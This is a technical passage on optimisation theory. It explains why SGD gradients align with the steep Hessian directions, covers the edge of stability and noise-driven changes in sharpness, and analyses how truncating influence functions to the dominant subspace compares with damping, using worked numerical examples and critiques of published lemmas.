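The limiting alignment also depends on how the noise varies with curvature. The limit is 93.1 per cent if the noise is equally strong in every direction, and above 99.9999 per cent if its variance grows as the square of the curvature. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* fits power laws relating noise variance to curvature within individual fully connected layers and reports exponents between 1 and 2. The exponent was close to 1 for squared-error loss and higher for cross-entropy, so noise proportional to the Hessian is a better assumption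 for squared error. With cross-entropy, we expect stronger concentration than in the worked example.

As with Theorem E.1, real training may be too short for the flattest directions to reach their limit. Consistent with this, *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports that in vision and language models, parameter variance settles in steep directions but keeps growing in nearly flat ones.

### Switching the noise off and on

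Song and colleagues tested the role of noise in real networks by changing the optimiser partway through training. They trained their digit network with SGD for 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, then switched to full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise. The gradient's alignment with the steep directions fell almost to zero soon after the switch. In the reverse experiment, it jumped to nearly 1 when they switched from full-batch training to SGD. The training loss and the largest curvatures changed fairly smoothly in both cases.

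All three of their small networks also had an alignment near zero when trained with full batches from the start, at the same learning rates. Yet in the comparison they plotted, the gap between the SGD and full-batch paths stayed much smaller than the distance either had travelled, so a small difference in position was enough to turn the gradient from the flat directions to the steep ones.

Two further tests varied the amount of noise. Song and colleagues added Gaussian noise to full-batch updates of the digit network, and larger noise produced higher alignment. They then trained the network with batches of 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 5,000 examples. Smaller batches gave higher alignment, although the loss curves were similar.

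They reproduced the pattern with the two-parameter loss

$$L(x,y)=\tfrac12(1000x^2+y^2),$$

which is the average of two "mini-batch" losses, $L+100xy$ and $L-100xy$. Each SGD step uses one of these at random, which adds an error of $\pm100y$ to the gradient along $x$. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a start at $(1,1)$, both SGD and full-batch training soon come close to the $y$ axis and then move slowly along it. The full-batch gradient turns towards $y$, while under SGD the gradient of $L$ keeps pointing mostly along $x$.

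While $y$ changes slowly, the steep displacement follows the recursion above, $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t\mp0.01y$, so its variance settles at $0.0001y^2/0.19$, or about $0.00053y^2$. The squared gradient is then about $526y^2$ along $x$ and $y^2$ along $y$, an alignment of 99.8 per cent. The noise shrinks in proportion to $y$, so the alignment stays this high even as the loss approaches zero, and high alignment late in training does not show that much noise remains.

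Song and colleagues propose that the loss of a real network has a similar local shape, steep along the dominant subspace, with a valley floor that descends along some direction in the bulk. This would also explain why the parameters hardly moved when they ran full-batch training and then kept only the dominant part of each update, since the parameters would already have been on the valley floor. The switching experiments are strong evidence that noise causes the alignment in these runs, but the valley shape of the networks' loss is plausible but unproven.

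In the worked example with $c=0.03$, switching to noise-free training would barely change the alignment of the per-example gradients, which influence functions use. If the noise comes from batches of 50, the covariance of these gradients is $50\times0.03=1.5$ times the Hessian. This gives them a typical squared length of about 165, compared with 1.1 for the mean gradient at step 20. Another 20 steps without noise would reduce the mean gradient's alignment from 91 per cent to practically zero, while the per-example gradients' alignment would stay at about 91 per cent. All examples have the same Hessian in this model, unlike real examples, but we can still see from it that the two alignments can have separate causes. The mean gradient's alignment depends on where noise has left the parameters, while the per-example gradients' alignment depends on how the examples differ from one another.

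### The critical step size

*Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, which shares an author, Minhak Song, with the projection experiments, studies the fall and later rise in the table. It analyses a quadratic loss under Gaussian gradient noise with fixed covariance, and derives the step size at which the expected alignment neither rises nor falls.

The derivation is easiest to follow when all steep directions have the same curvature $\lambda_D$ and all flat ones have $\lambda_B$. Let $D$ and $B$ be the squared lengths of the mean gradient's dominant and bulk parts. One step of SGD multiplies the expected value of $D$ by

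$$(1-\eta\lambda_D)^2+\eta^2\frac{e_D}{D},$$

where $e_D$ is the sum over steep directions of the squared curvature times the noise variance. The bulk factor has the same form, with $\lambda_B$, $e_B$ and $B$. Alignment rises when the dominant factor is the larger one. Setting the two factors equal and solving for $\eta$ gives the critical step size

$$\eta^*=\frac{2(\lambda_D-\lambda_B)}{\lambda_D^2-\lambda_B^2+e_D/D-e_B/B}.$$

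The paper's general formula allows the curvatures within each group to differ. When the step size is below $\eta^*$, shrinkage along the steep directions outweighs the new noise and the alignment falls, while above $\eta^*$ the alignment rises.

The critical step size changes during training because $D$ does. In the example with $c=0.03$, $e_D$ is 300. At the start, $D$ is 1,000, so noise hardly matters and $\eta^*$ is 0.199. The learning rate of 0.05 is well below this, so the alignment falls. By step 10, $D$ has shrunk to about 1, $e_D/D$ is about 300, and $\eta^*$ has dropped to 0.04999. The learning rate is now slightly above the critical value, so the alignment starts to rise slowly.

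If the alignment is already extremely high, no step size can raise it. The bulk part of the gradient is then so small that even a little noise enlarges it by a greater factor than it enlarges the dominant part. In the formula, $e_B/B$ becomes large enough to make the denominator negative. In the example with $D=1$, this happens above an alignment of about 99.99999 per cent. The paper calls this regime self-correcting. Let $m$ be the ratio of the smallest dominant curvature to the largest bulk curvature. The paper proves that the regime's threshold approaches 1 as $m$ grows, and that its distance from 1 is proportional to $1/m^2$.

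The theorem on rising alignment applies only while alignment is below a threshold, which is 91 per cent with the example's numbers. The direct calculation shows alignment rising well beyond that, so being below the threshold is sufficient but not necessary for alignment to rise.

Two further theorems describe training with a constant step size. If the parameters start far enough from the minimum along the steep directions, the expected alignment falls at every step of an initial phase, whose guaranteed length grows with the logarithm of the starting distance. Much later, it settles at

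$$\theta_\infty=\frac{\sum_{i\in D}\eta\lambda_i\kappa_i^2/(2-\eta\lambda_i)}{\sum_{i}\eta\lambda_i\kappa_i^2/(2-\eta\lambda_i)},$$

where $\kappa_i^2$ is the noise variance along $v_i$ and the upper sum covers only the dominant directions. Setting $\kappa_i^2=c\lambda_i$ gives the worked example's result.

The paper's simulations used 500 dimensions, 50 of them dominant, and ran for 30,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.003. For each ratio $m$ from 5 to 500, the alignment fell and then rose, and it ended closer to 1 for larger $m$.

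The proofs assume that the number of dimensions goes to infinity while the dominant subspace keeps a fixed share of them. In a classifier with ten outlier eigenvalues and 100,000 parameters, that share is 0.01 per cent, and it shrinks as the network grows. The proofs also hold the curvature and noise fixed, which is an idealisation. Gur-Ari and colleagues saw alignment start low and climb within about 50 steps. A quadratic with a fixed Hessian can't model the outliers emerging during that time.

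### When a projected step lowers the loss

The same model explains why keeping only the dominant part of each update stops progress. A step along one eigenvector changes the expected loss by

$$-\eta\lambda^2x^2+\tfrac12\eta^2\left(\lambda^3x^2+\lambda\kappa^2\right).$$

The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the second is the cost of overshooting and of noise. Adding these changes over a subspace $S$ shows that a step confined to it lowers the expected loss only if

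$$\eta<\eta_S=\frac{2\sum_{i\in S}\lambda_i^2x_i^2}{\sum_{i\in S}\left(\lambda_i^3x_i^2+\lambda_i\kappa_i^2\right)}.$$

(The paper's introduction misprints the cube in the denominator as a fourth power, but its theorem has the cube.)

At step 20 of the example with $c=0.03$, the limit for the dominant subspace is $2\times1/(10+30)=0.05$, which equals the learning rate. At this rate, dominant-only steps leave the loss unchanged on average, because the decrease from moving downhill cancels the increase from noise. The limit for the bulk is about 49, far above the learning rate, so bulk-only steps lower the expected loss. At any learning rate between the two limits, dominant-only steps raise the expected loss while bulk-only steps lower it.

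Which limit is higher depends on the alignment. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* proves that the bulk has the higher limit whenever the alignment is below a critical value, which approaches 1 as the gap in curvature grows. In the example at step 20, the critical value is above 0.9997.

The advantage of bulk-only steps disappears once training has fully converged. By then, every direction has reached its balance between shrinkage and noise, and both limits equal the learning rate. The paper therefore restricts its explanation to the stage before convergence. Song and colleagues switched algorithms while two of their networks were clearly still at that stage.

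The quadratic model explains the stalled loss, but not the slow rise that Song and colleagues saw in long runs of dominant-only training. In this model, the expected loss stays level if the steep directions start in balance with the noise and neither the curvature nor the noise changes.

### Oscillation without noise

A large step size can produce alignment without noise. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement by $1-\eta\lambda$, which equals $-1$ when $\lambda=2/\eta$. In the example spectrum, this happens in the steep directions at a learning rate of 0.2. Starting from a displacement of 1 in every direction, each steep coordinate keeps alternating between 1 and $-1$, while the flat coordinates slowly shrink. The alignment stays above 99.99 per cent, even though all the reduction in loss comes from the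 flat directions.

On a quadratic, this balance requires an exact step size, because the oscillation dies out if the step is any smaller and grows without limit if it is any larger. But real networks can stay at the edge of stability for long periods, with the largest curvature, or *sharpness*, hovering around $2/\eta$. Explaining this requires a loss whose curvature changes from place to place.

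Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, describe the explanation that Damian and colleagues gave in 2023. Let $x$ be the displacement along the steepest eigenvector, and let $y$ be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. To a first approximation,

$$x_{t+1}=-(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\eta\left(\alpha-\tfrac12\beta x_t^2\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which ordinary training raises the sharpness, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it.

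1. While $x$ is small, the sharpness rises at the rate $\alpha$ until it passes $2/\eta$.
2. Once $y$ is positive, $x$ changes sign at every step and grows.
3. When $x^2$ exceeds $2\alpha/\beta$, the sharpness starts to fall.
4. Once $y$ is negative, the oscillation shrinks and the sharpness can rise again.

The term $\tfrac12\beta x^2$ comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which are zero for a quadratic. During the cycle, the gradient along the steepest direction is roughly $2x/\eta$ and changes sign at every step. This component can make up most of the gradient's length, but successive steps along this direction mostly cancel.

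This fits what Song and colleagues observed in full-batch training, where alignment was high only at the edge of stability. They treat noise and oscillation as separate causes of alignment. In their SGD runs at low learning rates, the sharpness rose steadily and did not oscillate around a threshold, so noise was the likely cause. They attribute the alignment in SGD at high learning rates to both noise and oscillation.

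The theory of the edge of stability extends beyond quadratics, but only under certain assumptions. Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent follows the predicted oscillation for a limited number of steps, provided that only one eigenvalue is near the threshold and the loss satisfies several regularity conditions. They assumed that training tends to raise the sharpness, as has been observed in networks. *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size* (2026) studies the motion near a connected set of flat minima and finds that large steps act as gradient descent on the sharpness along that set, with an effective step size that grows with the parameters' squared distance from it.

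### How fluctuations lower the sharpness

With mini-batches, the sharpness usually settles below $2/\eta$, and further below it for smaller batches. Liao and colleagues derive the size of this gap by adding noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the gradient along the steepest direction. For the sharpness to stay constant on average, the mean of $x^2$ must be $2\alpha/\beta$, whatever the noise. For $x^2$ itself to stay constant,

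$$\mathbb{E}[x^2]=(1+\eta y)^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2]+\eta^2\sigma^2 .$$

Noise adds to the oscillation at every step, so the factor $(1+\eta y)^2$ must be below 1, which requires a negative $y$. Dropping the small term in $y^2$ and substituting $2\alpha/\beta$ gives

$$y\approx-\frac{\eta\beta\sigma^2}{4\alpha}.$$

Noise therefore lowers the sharpness without making the average oscillation larger. This derivation treats $x$ and $y$ as statistically independent, which is an approximation. Liao and colleagues report that the predicted gaps agreed with measurements in several kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10.

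Full-batch sharpness can therefore be a misleading sign of whether SGD is at its own edge of stability. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) instead proposes *batch sharpness*, the average curvature of each mini-batch's loss along that mini-batch's gradient, which does settle at $2/\eta$. The paper also distinguishes oscillations caused by noise from those caused by curvature. Most training oscillates in some way, so a jagged loss curve doesn't show which is the cause.

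*Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* (2026) argues that the dominant subspace matters mainly because it affects how sharpness changes, not because the loss falls there. Averaging the gradient over fluctuations in the dominant directions produces an extra term that reduces sharpness. As a simple example, suppose the loss is $\tfrac12\lambda(b)\,a^2$, where $a$ is a steep coordinate and the curvature $\lambda$ depends on a position $b$ along the valley. If $a$ fluctuates around zero with variance $V$, the average gradient along $b$ is $\tfrac12V\lambda'(b)$, so gradient descent moves along the valley towards lower curvature. Without fluctuations, $V$ is zero and so is this average gradient.

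In the paper's experiments, adding the derived term to full-batch gradient descent made its sharpness track that of SGD more closely. This is evidence that the fluctuations influence sharpness, but a closer match doesn't rule out other effects.

Such a term would also help explain why the sharpness fell under Song and colleagues' dominant-only updates and rose faster than usual under bulk-only ones. In full-batch training at the edge of stability, bulk-only updates pushed the sharpness above $2/\eta$ because they removed the oscillation that normally holds it down. The dominant part of the update can therefore affect training even when it does little to reduce the loss directly. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that noise usually favours flatter regions, where the sharpness is lower, but that this bias can reverse when label errors make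 the noise stronger in some directions than in others.

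## How much influence the discarded directions carry

Schioppa and colleagues (2021) give three reasons why it should be enough to compute influence in the dominant subspace: gradients align with that subspace during training, a quadratic approximation of the loss changes little without the small eigenvalues, and small eigenvalues amplify any noise in an estimated Hessian.

The evidence cited for the first reason comes from Ghorbani and colleagues. Their measurements and proof concern the full training-set gradient and mini-batch updates, so they are only indirect evidence about the per-example gradients in an influence score. The other two reasons are lemmas about influence estimates themselves.

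### The error bound on the quadratic form

Let $\theta$ be a displacement from the trained parameters. Removing an example with gradient $g$ from $n$ training examples moves the parameters approximately to the minimum of

$$Q(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\theta^\top H\theta-\tfrac1n\,g^\top\theta ,$$

which lies at $\theta^*=\tfrac1n H^{-1}g$. Lemma 1 compares $Q$ with a version $Q_k$ that uses only the top $k$ eigenvalues:

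$$0\le Q(\theta)-Q_k(\theta)\le\tfrac12\,|\lambda_{k+1}|\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The paper describes $Q_k$ as $Q$ restricted to the dominant subspace, which suggests that the linear and quadratic terms both lose their bulk parts. But the appendix proof subtracts only the quadratic terms, so the linear term must be the same in $Q$ and $Q_k$. If $g$ has any bulk component, this $Q_k$ has a slope but no curvature in some bulk direction, so it falls without limit and the truncated influence estimate can't be its minimum.

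Cutting the linear term as well gives a $Q_k$ whose minimum is the truncated estimate. The bound then fails, because at the true minimum

$$Q(\theta^*)-Q_k(\theta^*)=-\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i>k}\frac{(g\cdot v_i)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

This is negative when the discarded curvatures are positive, and its size is half the discarded self-influence, divided by $n^2$.

Even for the version in the proof, a small $\lambda_{k+1}$ doesn't make the bound small, because $\theta^*$ has large components in flat directions. In the example spectrum, with ten curvatures of 10 and 990 of 0.01, the squared length of $\theta^*$ is typically about $99{,}001/n^2$. The bound is therefore $0.005\times 99{,}001/n^2\approx 495/n^2$, while $Q(\theta^*)$ is about $-500/n^2$. The bound thus allows an error of up to 99 per cent of the size of $Q(\theta^*)$.

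By the second half of Lemma 1, an error of size $\varepsilon$ along $v_{k+1}$ raises $Q$ by $\tfrac12\lambda_{k+1}\varepsilon^2$ above its minimum. Schioppa and colleagues infer that errors in flat directions matter less. This is true for errors of equal size, since an error of 1 raises $Q$ by 5 in a steep direction of the example and by 0.005 in a flat one. But truncation makes larger errors in the flat directions, because the displacement it sets to zero is typically $10/n$ in a flat direction and $0.32/n$ in a steep one.

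The influence score multiplies the displacement along each direction by the query's gradient component, which is typically 3.2 in a steep direction and 0.1 in a flat one. Dropping a single direction, steep or flat, therefore changes the predicted loss by about $1/n$.

A good approximation of a matrix can have a bad inverse. The top eigenvectors give the best low-rank approximation of $H$, but the largest eigenvalues of $H^{-1}$ belong to the flattest directions. In the example, those eigenvalues are 100, while truncation keeps only the ten eigenvalues of 0.1. The truncated inverse's largest error in any direction is therefore 100, the same as for a matrix of zeros.

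Schioppa and colleagues also tried approximating the inverse Hessian directly, which favours the flattest directions. On a digit classifier with 800,000 parameters, using ten of these directions to find mislabelled images gave an average precision of 91.9 per cent, compared with 84.0 for the ten steepest. With 100 directions of each kind, the results were almost equal. Schioppa and colleagues did not consider the approach competitive, because every step of the search for the flattest directions requires its own iterative inversion. That inversion also adds damping, so the resulting directions may not have been the flattest.

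### Shares of influence at different levels of damping

Suppose that the per-example gradients have mean zero and a covariance equal to the Hessian, as in the example spectrum. Then $g\cdot v_i$ has variance $\lambda_i$, and components along different eigenvectors are uncorrelated. With damping $\delta$, the mean self-influence is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i\frac{(g\cdot v_i)^2}{\lambda_i+\delta}\right]=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\delta}.$$

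For a query gradient $q$ drawn independently from the same distribution, each product $(q\cdot v_i)(g\cdot v_i)$ has mean zero and variance $\lambda_i^2$. The variance of the scores between different examples is therefore

$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i^2}{(\lambda_i+\delta)^2}.$$

Truncation keeps the first $k$ terms of each sum. The kept and discarded parts of a score are uncorrelated, so the correlation between truncated and full scores is the square root of the dominant subspace's share of the full scores' variance.

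Take $\delta=0.1$. Each steep direction adds $10/10.1=0.99$ to the mean self-influence and each flat one adds $0.01/0.11=0.091$, for totals of 9.9 and 90. The squares of these terms add up to 9.8 and 8.2, so the correlation is $\sqrt{9.8/18.0}=0.74$. Repeating the calculation for other amounts of damping gives:

| Damping $\delta$ | Dominant share of mean self-influence | Correlation of truncated with full scores between different examples |
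|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.74 |
| 1 | 48% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 83% | above 0.99 |

The alignment of a typical per-example gradient is 91 per cent in every row, because damping doesn't change the gradients. Truncation can therefore discard anywhere from almost none to almost all of the influence at the same alignment.

The two columns differ because the terms from the flat directions add up in self-influence but mostly cancel in scores between different examples. With damping of 1, the flat directions contribute 9.8 to the mean self-influence but typically only 0.3 to a score between two examples, compared with 2.9 from the steep directions.

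The same correlations apply to sums of scores over random subsets of examples, which the linear datamodeling score (LDS) requires. If the full scores predicted retraining perfectly, the truncated scores would have an LDS close to the correlation in the table. Wang and colleagues found empirically that projecting onto high-curvature directions lowers LDS.

Mislabelled examples are easier to find than the self-influence column suggests. If a wrong label triples every component of the gradient, it multiplies the self-influence by nine in both subspaces. Without damping, the self-influence in the dominant subspace would average 90 for such an example and 10 for a clean one. If the gradient components are Gaussian, the clean values have a standard deviation of only about 4.5. The mislabelled example can therefore still rank near the top after truncation discards 99 per cent of the self-influence.

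Real examples also aren't independent draws from one distribution. Papyan found that gradients cluster by class and that the class centres account for the steepest directions. Two examples of the same class should therefore have a high truncated score almost regardless of what else they have in common. Truncated scores are probably better for identifying which class influenced a prediction than which examples within that class did.

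### How much damping is appropriate

A damped score is not necessarily a poorer estimate than an undamped one, because retraining stops after a finite number of steps. Suppose one removes an example from a trained model's data and continues with full-batch gradient descent at learning rate $\eta$. On a quadratic loss, after $T$ steps a direction with curvature $\lambda$ has a weight of

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda)^T}{\lambda}$$

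instead of $1/\lambda$. In the example spectrum with $\eta=0.05$, the steep directions reach their full weight of 0.1 within 20 steps. The flat ones have a weight of about 1 by then, 10 after 200 steps and 63 after 2,000 steps, on their way to 100. The correlation of truncated scores with the actual changes falls from above 0.99 after 20 steps to 0.73 after 200 and 0.16 after 2,000.

Truncation is therefore most accurate for predicting the effect of brief fine-tuning. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) argue that influence functions can only predict the effect of brief fine-tuning anyway. They prove an upper bound on how far two training runs can diverge when their losses differ slightly, and find in experiments that influence predictions become less accurate as training continues. If that holds generally,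 the predictions may fail for other reasons before the flattest directions have much effect.

### Gradients that fall faster than the curvature

The table depends heavily on the assumption that squared gradient components are proportional to curvature. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* reported exponents between 1 and 2. If the variance of $g\cdot v_i$ is proportional to $\lambda_i^s$, the undamped example spectrum gives:

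| Exponent $s$ | Alignment | Dominant share of self-influence | Correlation of truncated with full scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 1% | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 99.7% | 24% | 0.95 |
| 2 | 99.99% | 91% | above 0.99 |

With an exponent of 1.5, truncation preserves most of the ranking between different examples, even though three quarters of the self-influence is still in the flat directions. Anyone relying on truncation would need to know how quickly gradient components shrink relative to curvature. A reported alignment of "over 90 per cent" is too coarse to show this, since it is true of all three rows.

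Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics*, define a quantity that depends on the same ratio. Their *effective dimension* is

$$p_\star=\operatorname{Tr}\left(H^{-1/2}GH^{-1/2}\right),$$

where $G$ is the covariance of the per-example gradients and both matrices refer to the whole population from which the data come. If $G$ and $H$ have the same eigenvectors, $p_\star$ is the sum over directions of the gradient variance divided by the curvature. This is also the mean undamped self-influence.

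When $G=H$, the effective dimension $p_\star$ equals the number of parameters $p$, which is 1,000 in the example. Fisher and colleagues also consider spectra that decay at different rates. If the gradient variance falls exponentially with rank and the curvature falls only as a power of rank, $p_\star$ stays bounded however many parameters the model has, and almost all the influence lies in a limited number of steep directions. If the gradient variance falls more slowly than the curvature, $p_\star$ can be much larger than $p$, and the flat directions have even more weight than in the worked example.

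### Noise in the estimated Hessian

Lemma 2 is the strongest of the three arguments for truncation. Let $y=H^{-1}g$ be the exact answer, and suppose that the program has only a noisy matrix $H+E$, where the error $E$ has mean zero. It solves $(H+E)\hat y=g$. Subtracting $Hy=g$ and ignoring the product of the two errors gives $H(\hat y-y)\approx-Ey$. Along $v_i$ the error is therefore $-(v_i\cdot Ey)/\lambda_i$, with variance

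$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat y\cdot v_i)\approx\frac{\tau_i^2}{\lambda_i^2},\qquad \tau_i^2=\operatorname{Var}(v_i\cdot Ey).$$

Schioppa and colleagues assume that the noise is isotropic, meaning that it is equally strong in every direction. Under this assumption, $\tau_i$ is roughly the same for every direction, so a direction with a thousandth of another's curvature has a million times its variance.

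Dropping a direction removes this variance but introduces a bias, because truncation sets the component $(g\cdot v_i)/\lambda_i$ of $y$ to zero. The variance and the squared bias both have $\lambda_i^2$ in the denominator, so the curvature cancels in the comparison, and dropping the direction is better when $(g\cdot v_i)^2<\tau^2$. For example, with $\tau^2=0.1$, keeping a flat direction gives an expected squared error of 1,000, while dropping it gives 100.

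A partial weight does better still. Multiplying the noisy component by a constant gives the smallest expected squared error when that constant is the signal variance divided by the signal plus noise variance:

$$\frac{1/\lambda_i}{1/\lambda_i+\tau^2/\lambda_i^2}=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\tau^2}.$$

The direction's total weight becomes $1/(\lambda_i+\tau^2)$, which is ordinary damping with $\delta=\tau^2$. In the example, this lowers the squared error from 100 to 91 in each of the 990 flat directions, so the small gains add up. Damping is therefore the better remedy under the lemma's noise model when gradient variance is proportional to curvature.

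Isotropic noise is also a questionable assumption. If the program estimates the Gauss–Newton matrix from a random sample of $B$ examples, directions with little curvature also have little noise. To see how much this matters, suppose the vectors whose outer products make up the matrix are Gaussian with covariance $H$. The variance along $v_i$ is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat y\cdot v_i)\approx\frac1B\left(\frac{g^\top H^{-1}g}{\lambda_i}+(y\cdot v_i)^2\right).$$

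In the example spectrum, the error variance is about $1{,}001/B$ times the squared signal in every direction. With a sample of $B = 10{,}000$ examples, that is about 10 per cent, so noise is no reason to prefer steep directions over flat ones. But the approximation requires many more examples than directions. With fewer examples than directions, as in most large networks, the sampled matrix has zero eigenvalues, and some form of damping or truncation is unavoidable.

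Fisher and colleagues prove a related bound for generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the squared error of an influence estimate from $n$ examples is at most $p_\star^2/(\mu_\star n)$, where $\mu_\star$ is the smallest curvature. When much of a model's influence lies in flat directions, estimating it well may therefore take a lot of data.

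Their experiments give truncation some support. They fine-tuned the language model BART to answer factual questions and compared several ways of estimating a training example's influence on the test loss, using a long computation with 5,000 training examples as the reference. With up to 200 training examples, the low-rank method of Schioppa and colleagues had the smallest error, and with more data all the methods performed equally well. We would expect this if truncation reduces variance. But they measured absolute error on a handful of examples, and estimates that are too close to zero can have a low absolute error when the true influences are small.

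### A bound for low-rank influence

Fisher and colleagues also bound the error of truncation directly. They treat influence as a vector, $I=-H^{-1}g$, and measure errors with the squared length $\lVert u\rVert_H^2=u^\top Hu$. The truncated vector $I_k$ satisfies

$$\lVert I_k-I\rVert_H^2=\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i(I\cdot v_i)^2\le\lVert I\rVert^2\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i .$$

Substituting $I\cdot v_i=-(g\cdot v_i)/\lambda_i$ into the exact expression gives $\sum_{i>k}(g\cdot v_i)^2/\lambda_i$, so the squared error equals the discarded self-influence. In the example, this is 990 out of a total of 1,000, while the upper bound is about $99{,}001\times9.9$, or 980,000.

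To express the error as a fraction of the total, the paper replaces $\lVert I\rVert^2$ with the larger quantity $\lVert I\rVert_H^2/\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue. With $\kappa$ as the largest possible curvature divided by $\lambda_{\min}$, the fraction is then at most a constant times

- $\kappa/k^{\beta-1}$, if the eigenvalues fall at least as fast as $i^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta>1$;
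- $\kappa e^{-\nu k}$, if they fall at least as fast as $e^{-\nu i}$.

These formulas can't show that a modest $k$ is enough, even when the spectrum decays quickly. Their bound on the relative error is never below 1 unless $k=p$, and truncation can't lose more than the whole vector anyway. Both formulas are upper limits on $\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min}$, and every discarded eigenvalue is at least $\lambda_{\min}$, so this sum is at least $p-k$. Fisher and colleagues conclude that low-rank approximation works well for exponential decay, but $\kappa$ cancels the benefit in these bounds. Fast decay makes the Hessian easier to approximate, but it also makes the smallest eigenvalues smaller and their inverses larger.

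The first inequality can still be informative if $\lVert I\rVert$ is small, but this requires the influence vector to have little length in flat directions, which would have to be checked separately. For a score between two examples, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the error to the square root of the product of their discarded self-influences. In the example this limit is 990, but the discarded terms have random signs and partly cancel, so the typical error is $\sqrt{990}\approx31$. The part of the score from the dominant directions is typically only about 3.

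### Directions with exactly zero curvature

Some directions contribute nothing to influence, so dropping them is correct. For a network with one output $f$, the Gauss–Newton curvature along a unit vector $v$ is the average of $\ell''(f)(\nabla f\cdot v)^2$ over the training examples. If this average is zero and $\ell''$ is positive, $\nabla f\cdot v$ is zero for every example. Every training gradient $\ell'(f)\nabla f$ then has a zero component along $v$, so the term for $v$ in every influence score is also zero.

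A one-output model with a million parameters and 50,000 training examples has at least 950,000 exactly flat directions. Damping handles these as well as discarding them does, since the training gradients have zero component along them, and multiplying zero by a weight of $1/\delta$ still gives zero. But keeping only ten eigenvectors may also discard up to 49,990 directions that do have some curvature.

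Schioppa and colleagues (2023) treat a Hessian with zero eigenvalues in two steps. They first hold the parameters fixed along the exactly flat directions and apply the usual formula in the others. This step is exact for the restricted problem and doesn't require the loss to be convex. They then approximate the remaining subspace with the top $k$ eigenvectors, which discards the directions of small curvature. The example spectrum has no exactly flat directions, so the first step would keep all 1,000 directions and the second would keep ten.

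They preferred truncation to damping partly because some eigenvalues were negative. In one of their image classifiers, the most negative eigenvalue was about $-5$, while the regularisation was around $10^{-4}$. Making every eigenvalue positive would have required damping of more than 5, which is much larger than many of the eigenvalues. Methods that use the Gauss–Newton matrix avoid this problem.

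Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, reach a similar rule by following the training process. They track how a small change in one example's weight affects the parameters at each SGD step. They prove that, in runs that converge to a local minimum, the effect approaches

$$H^{+}g+r_0 .$$

Here $H^+$ is the *pseudo-inverse*, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros unchanged. The vector $r_0$ lies in the exactly flat directions and may depend on the course of training.

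Two of the theorem's conditions limit how far this result applies. First, the example's gradient must have no component in the exactly flat directions, since otherwise nothing would stop the parameters from drifting along them. Symmetries of the network can guarantee this. For example, in a model that computes $abx$ from an input $x$, doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves every example's loss unchanged. Second, the non-zero eigenvalues must stay above some positive minimum. The theorem gives these eigenvalues their full weight of $1/\lambda$ however small the minimum is, so it doesn't support dropping directions that are merely close to flat.

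Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the theorem on a small regression network that predicts the strength of concrete. Late in training, the influence formula's predictions correlated at about 0.9 with those from tracking every step. The query gradients had only a tiny component in the exactly flat directions, so the unknown vector $r_0$ hardly affected the predictions.

### Dropping, flattening or damping the bulk

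A method that knows only the top $k$ eigenvectors doesn't have to give the other directions a weight of zero. It can treat their curvature as zero and then add damping, which gives them all a weight of $1/\delta$. The score becomes

$$\frac{q\cdot g}{\delta}-\sum_{i\le k}\left(\frac1\delta-\frac1{\lambda_i+\delta}\right)(q\cdot v_i)(g\cdot v_i).$$

The first term weights every direction equally, and the sum corrects the weights of the steep ones. This "flattening" needs no additional eigenvectors, but it needs the inner product of the two full gradients. Truncation takes much less memory, because it needs only $k$ numbers per example.

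Flattening looks almost perfect in the example spectrum because all 990 flat directions have the same curvature. In a more realistic test, the ten steep directions still have curvature 10, but the bulk curvatures decline gradually through $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13$ and so on down to $\tfrac1{990}$. This is close to the inverse relation with rank that Meterez and colleagues measured in a language model. If gradient variance again equals curvature, the alignment is 93 per cent. The table shows how each shortcut correlates with a score that gives every direction its proper damped weight, $1/(\lambda_i+\delta)$.

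| Damping $\delta$ | Bulk weight 0 (dropping) | Bulk weight $1/\delta$ (flattening) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 10 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Flattening works well when $\delta$ is at least as large as the largest bulk curvature. With less damping, it gives far too much weight to the directions just outside the dominant subspace. At $\delta=0.1$, the steepest bulk direction should have a weight of 0.91 but gets 10, and flattening does slightly worse than dropping the bulk. A constant bulk weight of about 1.8 instead of 10 would raise the correlation from 0.67 to 0.88, but choosing that constant requires some knowledge of the bulk spectrum.

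Giving each direction its own damped weight requires an approximation of the whole inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, get one without computing the Hessian. Their method repeatedly adds random noise to the parameters, while the training loss and a penalty $\tfrac\gamma2\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2$ pull them back toward their trained values $w^*$. It records the losses on the training example and the query as the parameters move, and estimates the influence as the covariance of the two losses, up to sign.

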